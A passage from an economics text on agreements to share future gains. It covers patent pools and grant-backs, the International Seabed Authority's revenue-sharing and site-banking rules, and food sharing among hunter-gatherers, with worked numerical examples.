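Without such an exemption, the most promising inventors may refuse to join. Bittlingmayer argues that a company may expect its future patents to be so valuable that it would regret signing, and that the prospect of a payment can persuade it to stay. In the earlier example, the company with the invention worth 500 to each rival gets 450 by charging and 200 by sharing, so it needs an award of more than 250 to gain from sharing. If the licence is compulsory and the other two companies pay 130 each, the inventor ends up with 460 and they are left with 470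 each, compared with 300 each if everyone charges separately. All three are then better off than with no agreement.

In rough terms, the aircraft agreement required members to share a striking invention with one another but let them ask to be paid for it. This limited what a winner could earn from the other members without requiring it to give the invention away.

The calculation assumes that the winner loses no sales when its rivals use the invention. If exclusive use would let the winner take most of its rivals' customers, an award of 260 might be far too small. The cost also depends on who decides which patents are exceptional. Every owner has a reason to call its patent revolutionary, and a generous board could turn a promise of free sharing into an ordinary royalty system. The carmakers' arbitrators were strict in the only case they heard, while the aircraft board paid in more than a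 third of the cases it decided.

These records offer little evidence of how a pool would handle a real windfall. The carmakers honoured their agreement for ordinary inventions, but no invention ever met the Class B standard, so the agreement was never tested on a revolutionary one. The aircraft board's arbitration procedure worked for awards that were small compared with the payments to Wright and Curtiss.

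### Hidden inventions and missing ones

A company can join a pool while hiding an idea the other members will need, then patent it and demand a large payment. Lerner and colleagues argue that grant-backs exist mainly to prevent this. They cite Rambus, which belonged to JEDEC, an organisation that sets standards for computer memory. JEDEC required members to disclose relevant patents and applications. Rambus left in 1996, later extended a patent application it had filed in 1990, and sued a manufacturer whose chips followed the standard. Rambus maintained that it had thought of the extensions only after leaving, and outsiders find it very hard to check when a company had an idea.

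The grant-back has a drawback, because it also covers ideas that members really do have later. Suppose a pool of five equal members can earn 100 in total, but its technology turns out to need a missing invention that costs 20 to develop. In Lerner and colleagues' model, an outsider who patents that invention first can bargain for half of the earnings, leaving the pool with 50. A member that develops it under a grant-back saves the pool 50 but receives only a fifth of that, or 10. This is less than the 20 it would spend, so the member leaves the work to the outsider.

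Without the grant-back, the member would spend 20 developing the missing piece and collect 50. But a member that had been hiding the idea could also demand 50. In this example, the members do better with a grant-back if the chance that one of them is already hiding such an idea is at least 60% of the chance that one will find it later.

The model predicts grant-backs in pools whose patents work together, such as patents on different parts of one machine. If the patents cover rival ways of doing the same job, the owner of a crucial invention can make more money by staying out, so the pool has less need to guard against its members. Lerner and colleagues could not directly observe which kind of patents a pool contained, so they used antitrust lawsuits as a rough indicator, because pools of rival technologies seem more likely to attract them.

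As the model predicts, 70.6 per cent of the pools that had never been sued required grant-backs, compared with 34.9 per cent of those that had, a statistically significant difference. But courts also objected to pools for other reasons, including price fixing and the exclusion of new members. The sample leans towards disputed pools, because many of the contracts survived only as court exhibits.

Lerner and colleagues also report that grant-backs don't seem to have influenced the decision to sue. The aircraft case looks like an exception. Bittlingmayer notes that the Justice Department then had a list of nine forbidden licensing practices, including requiring a licensee to hand over patents it acquired later, which the aircraft agreement effectively did.

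### Did pools slow invention?

If companies must share their discoveries, they may wait for one another to do the research. *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) provides the most systematic evidence on pools and invention. It covers pools in 20 American industries during the 1930s, when the government had relaxed antitrust enforcement in the hope of ending the Depression.

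Lampe and Moser's data cover 75,396 patent applications between 1921 and 1948. The patent office sorts inventions into narrow technical categories. Lampe and Moser compared 433 categories that contained pool patents with 828 that examiners had marked as closely related, before and after each pool formed. This removes the effect of industry-wide changes, such as a fall in demand.

After a pool formed, patent applications in a category fell by 14 per cent for each additional patent the pool included. The decline was consistently clear from the sixth year. The two groups of categories had followed similar trends before the pools formed, which makes it less likely that companies formed pools where invention was already slowing.

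Fewer patents may not mean less invention, because companies in a pool have less need for patents whose only use is to threaten rivals. Lampe and Moser therefore gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, and the decline was smaller but still 11 per cent. They also looked at the film industry, where Kodak and Technicolor had been trying separately to replace an expensive colour process that used three strips of film. After they pooled their patents in 1934, work on a cheaper single-strip method slowed.

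This is good evidence that some pools discouraged invention, but it doesn't show that sharing future patents was the cause. Lampe and Moser did not compare pools that had grant-backs with pools that lacked them. About 97 per cent of the inventions in their data came from companies outside the pools. The decline remained when they excluded members' patents, so free-riding among members can't explain why outsiders invented less.

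Lampe and Moser found that almost the entire decline came from technologies in which the pool had combined the patents of competing companies. They suggest this happened because outsiders now had to face all the members together in court, and because some members had agreed to divide markets. An agreement without those features might do less harm. For other pools, studies they cite found less invention after the sewing-machine pool but slightly more companies entering the market after a pool for open-source software.

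On the other hand, free access makes it cheaper for followers to build on others' work. They avoid lawsuits, separate negotiations with every owner, and the problem of several owners each charging a high fee for one part of the same product. Bittlingmayer adds that companies have reasons to invent besides royalties. After years of patent fights, Curtiss himself began to think it best to "let the patents go, and go after the business".

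Bittlingmayer points out that airliners became far faster and cheaper to run while the aircraft agreement was in force. Typical cruising speeds rose from under 200 miles per hour in the 1930s to over 500 in the 1960s. But the agreement didn't cover engines, and the government paid for much military research, so this record doesn't show how quickly aircraft structures would have improved without the pool.

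A better comparison is the 1926 American law that strengthened legal protection for the design of military aircraft bodies, which had previously had little. Hanlon and Jaworski (2019) found that this increased innovation in aircraft bodies but slowed it in engines, where the rules had not changed. Stronger rights for the companies that designed the bodies seem to have discouraged the companies that made the engines. A sharing agreement could have the opposite effects, discouraging leaders and encouraging followers, so whether it speeds up invention overall depends on how much the followers contribute.

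### Rival pools for the same standard

Companies that design a technical standard together are well placed to agree early on the price of licensing their patents, because until they settle the design, nobody knows for certain whose patents every manufacturer will need. But they often leave the price until afterwards, when each patent owner knows how strong its bargaining position is.

DVDs were an early example of a product whose patents were split between pools. Lerner and colleagues list two DVD pools, one formed in 1998 with three members and the other in 1999 with six. A manufacturer therefore had to deal with both groups to make a DVD player.

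The split was worse for HEVC, a video compression standard completed in 2013. Companies that contributed technology had generally promised to license the necessary patents on reasonable terms, but they had not agreed on a total price or how to divide it. Between 2014 and 2017, patent owners set up three pools: MPEG LA, HEVC Advance and Velos Media. Other owners stayed out and offered their own licences. A device maker that had paid one pool could still need licences from the other pools and from the owners outside them.

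In 2015 a group of companies that included Google, Amazon and Netflix founded the Alliance for Open Media to develop a competing format, AV1. While the format was still being designed, its members agreed to grant royalty-free licenses to any of their patents it required. The agreement bound only members, so an outside patent owner could still demand payment.

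## Revenue sharing from the deep seabed

Almost every country has joined an agreement to share the income from minerals that nobody has yet mined commercially. Most of the interest is in polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The HMS Challenger expedition discovered them in 1873, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). They lie mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

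On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spent more than three hours arguing that deep-seabed minerals should benefit everyone, "with particular regard to the needs of poor countries". Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report on how to distribute any future income, treats the speech as the origin of the present system. Pardo estimated that an international agency could have $5 billion a year for poor countries by 1975. But he assumed that the international zone would start about 12 nautical miles from shore, or where the water reached a depth of 200 metres, so it would have included a great deal of offshore oil.

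In December 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind", a legal principle under which its minerals belong to no state and must benefit everyone. The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. The declaration set no revenue-sharing percentages and did not fix where the international zone began, so governments could support it without knowing what it would cost them.

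Negotiating those details took until 1982. By then coastal states had secured the minerals within 200 nautical miles of their shores, and on any part of their continental shelves that extended further. This gave them most of the oil that Pardo had hoped to share. Everyone else was left mainly with nodules, whose value was much harder to predict.

Countries were also less uncertain about who stood to gain than they appeared to be. Nobody knew whether nodules would ever be profitable or which company would mine them first, but it was clear which countries had the ships, engineers and capital. The countries that expected to do the mining were the hardest to satisfy, as Buchanan and Tullock's argument about dominant groups would suggest.

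### The terms of 1982

Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, signed in December 1982, put the principle into a treaty. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining in the international zone on behalf of humankind. All parties to the Convention sit in its Assembly, which elects a 36-member Council to oversee the mining system. Article 140 requires the Authority to share the financial and other economic benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing states (ISA, *Law of the Sea*, 2022).

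The Authority was also to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, so that poorer countries could take part in the industry as well as collect money from it. Members promised to finance the Enterprise's first mine by providing half the cost in interest-free loans and guaranteeing its borrowing for the other half.

Private and state-owned companies, known as contractors, would need the Authority's permission to mine. They would pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year once they had a contract. When production began, a contractor could choose between two ways of paying:

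| | Charge on the value of metal produced | Share of profit from mining |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 5% for ten years, then 12% | None |
| Second option, until the contractor recovers its development costs with interest | 2% | 35% to 50%, rising with the rate of return |
| Second option, afterwards | 4%, or 2% in a year of low returns | 40% to 70%, rising with the rate of return |

Suppose a contractor mines metal worth $1 billion in an early year and makes a profit of $300 million, with a return on investment below 10 per cent. Under the first option, the contractor owes $50 million. Under the second, it owes $20 million plus 35 per cent of the profit from mining itself, excluding transport and processing. For a contractor that did all three, the treaty required at least a quarter of the total profit to be counted as coming from mining. At that minimum, the contractor owes about $46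 million in all under the second option.

Under the first option, the Authority would have received the same percentage of sales however profitable the mine was, while under the second it would eventually have received 70 per cent of any mining profit above a 20 per cent return. This is a rare case of negotiators writing down in advance that a very profitable miner should pay a higher rate, although they also let the miner choose the first option instead within a year of starting production.

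Contractors also had to share their technology. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment or know-how on the open market, it could require a contractor to supply what the contractor itself used, on fair commercial terms. Developing states mining a reserved area (explained below) could make the same demand. This duty would have lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. The treaty also capped seabed nickel production to protect countries that mined on land.

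### One side divides, the other chooses

Site banking is the method by which the Authority obtains a share of the seabed before anyone mines it. For nodules it works as follows:

1. The applicant identifies an area large and rich enough for two mines.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority all its data on both.
3. The Authority has 45 days to choose one part. It can take another 45 days if it asks an independent expert to check that the data are complete.
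4. When the two sides sign a contract, the applicant gets the part the Authority didn't choose. The other becomes a reserved area, where only the Enterprise or developing states may mine, with or without partners.

The procedure resembles sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. If the whole area is worth 200 and the applicant divides it into parts worth 120 and 80, the Authority takes the larger part and leaves the applicant with 80. The applicant does best by making the parts equal and keeping 100. The two sides don't have to trust each other's sense of fairness or agree on what the area is worth in dollars.

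However, two people dividing a cake can both see it, whereas a seabed applicant has surveyed the area and may know more than it discloses. Suppose the area is worth 240, including a rich patch worth 40 that the applicant leaves out of its data. It draws the line so that the part without the patch appears to be worth 105 and the other 95. The Authority takes the part that looks more valuable, and the applicant keeps ground that is actually worth 135. If the applicant had made the two parts look equal, the Authority might have chosen the one with the patch. So hiding data helps the applicant only if it can influence which part the Authority chooses, and the expert's check is meant to make that harder.

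Choosing a seabed area differs from choosing a slice of cake because the Authority can't profit from a reserved area unless somebody has the money and equipment to mine it. An area worth 100 to an experienced mining company may be worth very little to a body that has neither. In 1982, the duty to share technology and the promised finance were supposed to solve this problem.

Site banking nevertheless avoids the main weakness of a grubstake, which is that the prospector pays only after he has found something. The Authority takes its area at the outset, while the applicant still needs its permission, so there is no later payment to evade. Site banking also avoids the rival engineering studies that oil companies commission when they recalculate their shares, because the applicant proposes the division and the Authority only has to choose one of the two parts.

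Site banking is also the only part of the sharing system that has been used regularly, because the Authority has issued exploration contracts for 25 years. The results have been mixed. Nauru and Tonga, both small Pacific states, each sponsored a company to explore reserved areas. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, owns both companies, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining. The sponsoring states can expect payments from any mining, but much of the profit would go to the kind of foreign investor that already had access to the unreserved half.

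### Why the United States objected, and what changed in 1994

The Reagan administration accepted much of the Convention but rejected Part XI. It objected to the production limits and to compulsory technology transfer, which would force companies to help a competitor. It also thought the voting rules gave too little influence to the countries that would pay for the system and do most of the mining. Finally, it objected that a review conference, due 15 years after commercial mining began, could eventually adopt amendments that bound states without their consent, which for the United States would have bypassed the Senate.

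In April 1982 the negotiating conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, together with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. Britain and West Germany abstained and later refused to sign. Several industrial countries had their own seabed mining laws by then or passed them soon afterwards.

Developing countries had a reasonable answer to the objection about technology. If only a handful of companies could reach the nodules, an equal right to mine them was worth little to anyone else. Those companies would also be taking minerals that, under the 1970 declaration, did not belong to them. But developing countries needed the industrial countries' companies to mine and their governments to finance the Enterprise, so the holdouts had a strong bargaining position.

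By the early 1990s metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked a long way off, so less was at stake. In November 1993 the Convention received its sixtieth ratification and was due to take effect a year later with hardly any industrial countries as members. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement to modify Part XI.

| | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance a mine; it must start with joint ventures |
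| Technology | Contractors can be compelled to supply it on commercial terms | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures; the Authority may ask contractors to cooperate |
| Payments by contractors | Rates set in the treaty | Rates left for later rules, within the range for similar mining on land |
| Annual fee before production | $1 million | None |
| Production | Limits based on demand for nickel | No limits, but restrictions on subsidies |
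| Developing countries that lose income from mining on land | A system of compensation | Assistance paid from the Authority's surplus funds |
| Council votes on matters of substance | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Normally two-thirds if consensus fails, but a majority of any one group of states can block |
| Review conference | Could bind states that disagreed | Removed |

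The technology clause shows how far the developing countries retreated. In the text reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the Enterprise and developing states "shall seek to obtain such technology on fair and reasonable commercial terms". The Agreement also created a Finance Committee, which decides substantive matters by consensus and has seats reserved for the five largest contributors to the Authority's budget. The Assembly and Council must take the committee's advice into account when they write rules for sharing benefits, so rich countries gained considerable influence over how the money will be divided.

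Site banking survived in a weaker form. If the Enterprise does not apply to work a reserved area within 15 years, the contractor that gave up the area may apply for it, provided it offers to make the Enterprise a joint-venture partner. The 15 years start when the area becomes reserved or when the Enterprise begins to operate independently, whichever is later. As of July 2026, the Enterprise had an interim director-general but did not yet have a mine.

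Unusually, states renegotiated the 1982 bargain before there was any gain to divide. The states likely to gain most refused to join until the others removed the terms they disliked most. If developing countries had insisted on the original text, they might have kept a larger share of an industry in which none of the leading companies took part.

The concessions brought in most of the holdouts, including Britain, Germany and Japan. By March 2026, the International Seabed Authority had 172 members, of which 155 had also joined the 1994 Agreement (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The other 17 take part in the Authority's work under the Agreement's terms in practice. The United States signed the Agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention.

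### Payments from the outer continental shelf

Article 82 of the Convention covers a different part of the seabed, where continental shelves extend more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. During the negotiations, many states regarded this outer part as common heritage. Bombaka and Tippet explain in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* that these states eventually accepted the coastal states' rights in exchange for payments.

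Under the official United Nations text, a coastal state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1 per cent of the value or volume produced in the sixth year. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 per cent in the twelfth year, and stays there. The state can pay in money or in kind. A developing country that is a net importer of a mineral owes nothing on it. The Authority passes the payments on to the Convention's parties, giving particular weight to the least developed and landlocked states.

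For a site that produces oil worth $1 billion a year for 20 years, the payments come to $840 million, or 4.2 per cent of the oil's value. The effective rate is lower if production peaks early, as it often does in an oil field, because production in the first five years is exempt.

No state is known to have made an Article 82 payment. The project most often expected to trigger the first one, Bay du Nord off Newfoundland, has not yet produced oil, and Canada would owe nothing until its sixth year of production. There is also no settled way to distribute the money. Cooper reports that in July 2025 the Assembly was still asking whether and how a proposed fund could handle it.

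This arrangement is closer to a purchase than to insurance. The states with wide continental shelves knew who they were, although they did not know how much oil or gas lay beneath them. They received recognition of their rights at once, in return for payments that would fall due decades later. When the first payment is due, a coastal state will already have what it bargained for. But it will still want other countries to respect its maritime boundaries, which may be a better reason to pay than any penalty the Authority could impose.

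### Rules that are still unfinished

The Authority cannot receive a share of mining income until it approves a mine, and it has not finished the rules for approving one. At its July 2026 session, the Council was working on the third version of a combined draft. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and limits on monopolies. Months earlier, the Council had failed to agree on basic matters such as which minerals the rules would cover and whether parent companies would be liable for their subsidiaries. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, and they blame the lack of finished rules.

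In 2021, Nauru tried to speed up the mining rules by invoking a clause in the 1994 Agreement that gives the Council two years to complete them after a state announces that it intends to apply to mine. The deadline passed in 2023 with the rules unfinished. It is disputed whether the Authority must now consider an application anyway, and no company has submitted one.

By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on mining, mainly because scientists know little about life on the deep seabed and how mining would affect it. Other members want the rules finished soon. A moratorium would leave the sharing system untested for longer, but countries can reasonably decide that the expected income is not worth the damage.

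The legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue that the Authority cannot lawfully approve a mine until it has adopted rules for sharing the benefits as well as rules for mining, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*, a report on the mining news site MINING.COM. The benefit-sharing rules need the Assembly's approval and, unlike the mining rules, cannot apply provisionally. The Finance Committee produced its first draft framework only in 2024, 42 years after states signed the Convention. If Jaeckel and van Doorn are right, countries that expect little from the present proposals still have a way to delay mining until they get a better offer.

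The main proposal is a Common Heritage Fund. In Cooper's version, each eligible state could apply for grants up to a ceiling. The ceiling would depend on the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the country's share of world population and the inverse of its income per person, adjusted for its vulnerability to outside shocks. Before that adjustment, a country with a quarter of another's income per person and the same population would have a ceiling twice as high, while a country with 100 times the population and the same income per person would have one ten times as high.

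The fund would also pay for training and research centres. Supporters consider this a practical use of limited money. Critics object that Pardo wanted to reduce inequality between countries, but research programmes run by the Authority could end up helping the mining industry. Cooper leaves open the option of paying states directly.

### How much there might be to share

Bombaka and Tippet estimated in 2026 what developing countries would receive if six mines opened by the early 2030s. Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, commissioned their work. The table gives their figures in 2018 dollars.

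| Recipient | Per year, 2028–2030 | Per year, 2031–2035 | Per year, 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average African country | $344,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |
| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million |

This is roughly 0.001 per cent of the recipients' GDP in the first period. Bombaka and Tippet conclude that the payments are too small to justify mining. They add that the proposals guarantee no minimum, and that the Authority's administrative costs, the Enterprise and assistance to countries that mine on land are all funded before any money is distributed.

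Greenpeace's involvement is a reason to read the conclusions carefully, but most of the inputs came from the Authority's own studies. The revenue forecasts come from a model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Authority. The method of dividing the money, which gives greater weight to poorer and more vulnerable countries, comes from a 2025 report to the Finance Committee by the economist Dale Squires. Bombaka and Tippet read a 2022 study by the Authority as also indicating that the net revenue might be limited, uncertain and late, so there is no large disagreement here between the Authority and Greenpeace.

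Bombaka and Tippet's comparison of countries with companies is weaker. They report that contractors would receive 98 per cent of revenue at first and 94 per cent later, but contractors would have to pay for ships, equipment, energy and processing out of that share, and could still lose money. Bombaka and Tippet acknowledge that they cannot estimate profits reliably from public information.

The percentages are more useful for comparison with the 1982 treaty. They imply that the Authority would receive about 2 per cent of revenue at first and 6 per cent later, against 5 and then 12 per cent under the treaty's first option. If the final rules resemble the model, the changes made in 1994 will have roughly halved the Authority's share. However, lower rates might attract more mines, in which case the Authority could receive more money overall.

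The results also depend heavily on the formula. In this estimate Brazil gets about 50 times as much as the average Pacific island state, although several of those states are close to the likely mining areas. A formula based on square roots, like the one Cooper proposes, would probably narrow the gap.

For now, members pay the Authority rather than receive money from it. Its budget for 2025–2026 is $26.4 million, and members must cover its running costs until it has enough income from other sources. Countries have kept paying their dues and attending meetings for three decades, but the promise to share is untested because the Authority has no mining revenue to distribute.

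### Mining under American law

The most direct challenge to the agreement comes from the United States, which never joined it. In 1980 Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine in international waters. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), Congress intended the law as an interim measure until a treaty took effect. The law also imposed a tax of 0.75 per cent of the value of the metals, to build a fund in case the United States joined a treaty that required sharing. The tax expired in 1990, before any mining had taken place.

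The Metals Company announced in March 2025 that its American subsidiary would apply under this law. In January 2026 NOAA (2026) introduced a combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, and the company submitted one on 19 March for part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a notice published in August, confirmed that the application contained the required information and opened 60 days of public comment, with a hearing on 13 October.

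The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations* (Hupp, 2026), which summarises the company's call with investors three days later, describes the decision as certification, with a final environmental review and more public comment to follow, so it would not yet be permission to mine. NOAA had announced no decision on the combined application by early December. It had already certified an exploration-only application from the company, and two conservation groups sued over that certification on 30 September.

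Other companies have followed. An analysis by the news organisation Mongabay, in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), found that companies have sought or received American rights to an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the area the Authority has designated for mining there. Some of the claims overlap with areas the Authority has already contracted out or reserved for developing countries. If companies mined the reserved areas under American licences, they would take the share that site banking had set aside for those countries.

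The legal case for the American route is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and that mining on the high seas is a freedom, like fishing. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the 1980 act disclaims any sovereign or exclusive rights over the seabed. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, maintains that unilateral mining would violate international law. Supporters of her view argue that the common heritage principle now binds everyone because almost all states have long accepted it, and they can point to the American vote for it in 1970. But the United States has consistently objected to Part XI, and no court can easily compel it to comply.

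The United States is outside the seabed agreement, much as Socal was outside the Red Line agreement when it found Arabian oil and owed the partners nothing. The Metals Company's position is more awkward, because its subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga hold contracts with the Authority while its American subsidiary is applying to mine under American law instead. The Authority has been looking into possible breaches by contractors, and those two subsidiaries have challenged its procedure before the international tribunal that hears seabed disputes. If the parent company mines under American law and pays the Authority nothing, it will have evaded the sharing system, whether or not it has broken a contract.

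The principle of common heritage has held up better than the terms. The 1994 Agreement rewrote much of Part XI but left the principle intact, and in July 2026 the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive right to regulate mining in the international zone. Defending that right could soon cost some members money. Under Article 137, they must not recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the Convention. Yet Hupp reports that The Metals Company may send its first nodules to a plant in Japan, a member state, and that the Japanese government plans to pay up to half the cost of adapting the plant.

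## Food sharing among foragers

The seabed agreement has gone untested for decades because there have been no gains to share, but foragers, people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering, may have a large animal to divide several times a month. They have no written contracts or courts, but everyone in a camp usually knows before the hunters leave that the meat of a large animal will be shared. The custom therefore works much like an ex ante agreement, with the successful hunter as the winner. Hunters generally honour it, and anthropologists disagree about why.

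One explanation for food sharing is that it insures hunters against days without a kill. The Ache of eastern Paraguay lived entirely by foraging until the 1970s. *From Forest to Reservation* (Gurven, Hill and Kaplan, 2002) reports that an Ache man on a forest trip brought in about 4 kg of meat per day of hunting, but killed nothing on about 40 per cent of days. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt larger animals, some as large as giraffes, and fail much more often. *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work* (Hawkes, 1993) puts a Hadza hunter's chance of getting a large animal on a given day at about 3 per cent, so a hunter who relied on his own kills would wait about a month between them. If a camp's eight hunters share everything and their luck is independent, the camp gets an animal about every five days.

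### How much sharing steadies the supply

Suppose n hunters pool their catches and each takes an equal share. The variance of a share, which measures how widely it swings around its average, is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

where σ² is the variance of one hunter's catch and ρ is the correlation between any two hunters' luck. If ρ is 0, one man's success says nothing about another's, and if it is 1, they all succeed or fail together. The formula comes from adding up the catches. The total has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing the total among n people divides its variance by n².

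The table gives the variance of a share as a percentage of a lone hunter's.

| Hunters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 58% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 53% |

If six hunters have independent luck, sharing their catch equally removes most of the risk. If the correlation between their luck is 0.5, sharing removes less than half of it, and adding fourteen more hunters hardly helps, because the variance in each hunter's share can never fall below the correlation times the variance in a lone hunter's catch. Rain that drives the game away affects every hunter, just as the drought affected everyone in Ligon and colleagues' village.

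Sharing doesn't change the average amount of meat, but it gives the meat to people who benefit more from it. In Hawkes's illustration, a hunter brings ten portions to a camp of ten people. The first portion a person eats is worth one point to them, and the other nine together would add only one more. The camp gets two points if the hunter eats everything and ten if everyone eats one portion.

Gurven (2004), in *Reciprocal altruism and food sharing decisions among Hiwi and Ache hunter–gatherers*, asked how much a selfish hunter should give away if he expects only part of it back. The square-root utility from the earlier examples can illustrate his model. A hunter with 100 units of meat has a utility of 10 if he eats it all. Suppose instead that he keeps 25 and gives 12.5 to each of six neighbours, and each neighbour later returns half of what he received. If the returns arrive on six separate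 days when the hunter would otherwise have no meat, his total utility is 20. If they all arrive on the same such day, it is 11.1. Across the cases Gurven simulated, giving away half or three-quarters did well for many group sizes, and giving away everything was never the best choice.

### Evidence for insurance

Kaplan and Hill (1985) tested several explanations on Ache foraging trips in the early 1980s. Observers recorded who acquired each item and who ate it. Gurven, Hill and Kaplan later reanalysed 5,609 of these records, from the four most systematically sampled trips. These trips averaged seven families of two or more people, so an equal split would have meant giving away about 85 per cent of any item. Families gave away 89 per cent of their meat and 87 per cent of their honey, which both come in large packages, but only 59 per cent of the insect larvae they collected. On average, the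 hunter's family kept no more of his kill than anyone else got.

This pattern is consistent with insurance, but Kaplan and Hill found that their results for meat and honey also fit a rival explanation, in which hungry people take food and the owner lets them. They also noted that some foragers produced more than others over long periods, so the repayments did not fully balance.

Gurven looked for a closer link between giving and receiving. If sharing is insurance between self-interested people, a family should give more to families that give to it. He found this pattern among the Ache and among Hiwi foragers in Venezuela. It was usually stronger when he measured the food's value to the recipient instead of its quantity. Large families and those that produced little received more and gave less.

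However, families who live next to each other have more chances both to give food and to take it. Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* that a correlation between two families' transfers could therefore come from each taking food from the other. They ran a laboratory experiment to rule this out.

University students controlled figures in a simple video game. In each round, a player could go to a patch with a low but nearly certain return or one with a higher average return but much more risk. Players then put food into their own pots, which earned them money, or into someone else's. A pot held only 18 units, so a lucky player could have more food than he could use. Players could chat when their figures were close together, but they couldn't take food from each other, and nothing compelled them to keep a promise.

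Players who chose the safe patch hardly shared, while sharing among those who chose the risky patch increased dramatically over time. In *Risk & Sharing*, a psychology blog post about the experiment, Kurzban (2012) adds that players tracked who had shared with them and favoured those people.

The experiment is good evidence that people can discover mutual insurance on their own, without a court or a threat of theft. It is weaker evidence about why foragers share, because the design excluded the main alternative explanation, tolerated theft. In a later experiment, *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let players try to take food and let owners resist at a loss to both. Many players began by taking, but over time they moved to giving and repaying voluntarily.

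### Hunters who gave more than they got back

Hawkes argued that foragers share food even with people who contribute none, whereas insurance normally covers only those who pay the premium. In one camp of the !Kung people of Botswana and Namibia, a man with excellent dogs supplied about three-quarters of the meat during four weeks of 1964. Four of the camp's eleven men did no hunting, and there is no sign that anyone refused them a share. In Hadza camps observed for 130 days, two men provided 52 per cent of the meat, and men who never contributed any also ate it.

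Hawkes also compared what a man's family would keep if he hunted large game with what it would keep if he gathered plants.

| People | Family keeps from hunting | Family keeps from gathering |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung | About 2,600 calories a day | 4,000–6,000 a day, after processing |
| Ache (meat and honey) | 174 calories an hour | 580–1,330 an hour |
| Hadza | About 900 calories a day | 3,900–10,000 a day |

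The hunting column counts only the man's share of his own kills. A member of an insurance pool also receives part of everyone else's. If he would lose that by giving up hunting, the table understates what hunting is worth to him. Hawkes replies that he would not lose it, because foragers feed men who don't hunt. The argument therefore depends on whether people who stop giving still receive food.

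Meat also contains protein and fat that many plant foods lack. Hawkes's method implies that hunting fed an Ache or Hadza man's family better only if a calorie of meat was worth at least roughly 4 to 11 times as much as a calorie of plant food, depending on the estimate used for gathering. To avoid comparing meat with plants, she compared large game with small. Some Hadza men agreed to hunt and trap small animals for a time. They brought in much less meat on average, but they failed less often and did not have to share it widely. Her calculations suggest that a Hadza father who wanted to give his children meat as regularly as possible would have done better to hunt small animals.

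The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers so little time. The !Kung records cover a month, and a debt might take years to settle. Hawkes accepted that no short study could rule out such slow repayment, but argued that a hunter who gives in order to be repaid has no reason to keep feeding people who already owe him.

Her critics could also point to societies where successful hunters do receive more game than others. In a comment published with her article, the anthropologist Jon Altman wrote that this was true of the Gunwinggu of northern Australia. He argued that the only sure way for a man to get meat to his family was to kill the animal himself.

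Hawkes and colleagues' *Hadza meat sharing* (2001) used previously unpublished records and again found that Hadza sharing did not fit the idea of insurance, in which people give meat so that others will repay them later. A successful hunter did not control who got the meat. Hawkes (2010) reports that the hunter's household received, on average, 5 per cent of the meat from animals under 180 kg and about 10 per cent from larger ones. Both shares are below the eighth it would get from an equal split in a typical camp.

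The most complete record of individual gifts comes from the Meriam, who live on islands in Australia's Torres Strait. Bliege Bird, Bird and colleagues (2002), in *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing*, recorded what happened to 121 of the 123 turtles that people on Mer Island caught in a year. The catching households made 1,199 transfers to other households and to feasts. Excluding feasts, turtle meat passed between 118 pairs of households, and in 106 of them it went only one way. Households that gave away more turtle did not receive significantly more, apart from one that had hosted the island's New Year dance competition.

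Bliege Bird and colleagues also compared nine kinds of fishing and shellfish collecting to see whether people shared the riskiest catches most. The size of the catch predicted sharing much better than the chance of failure did. For example, spearfishers came home with nothing about half the time, but their catches were usually too small to share.

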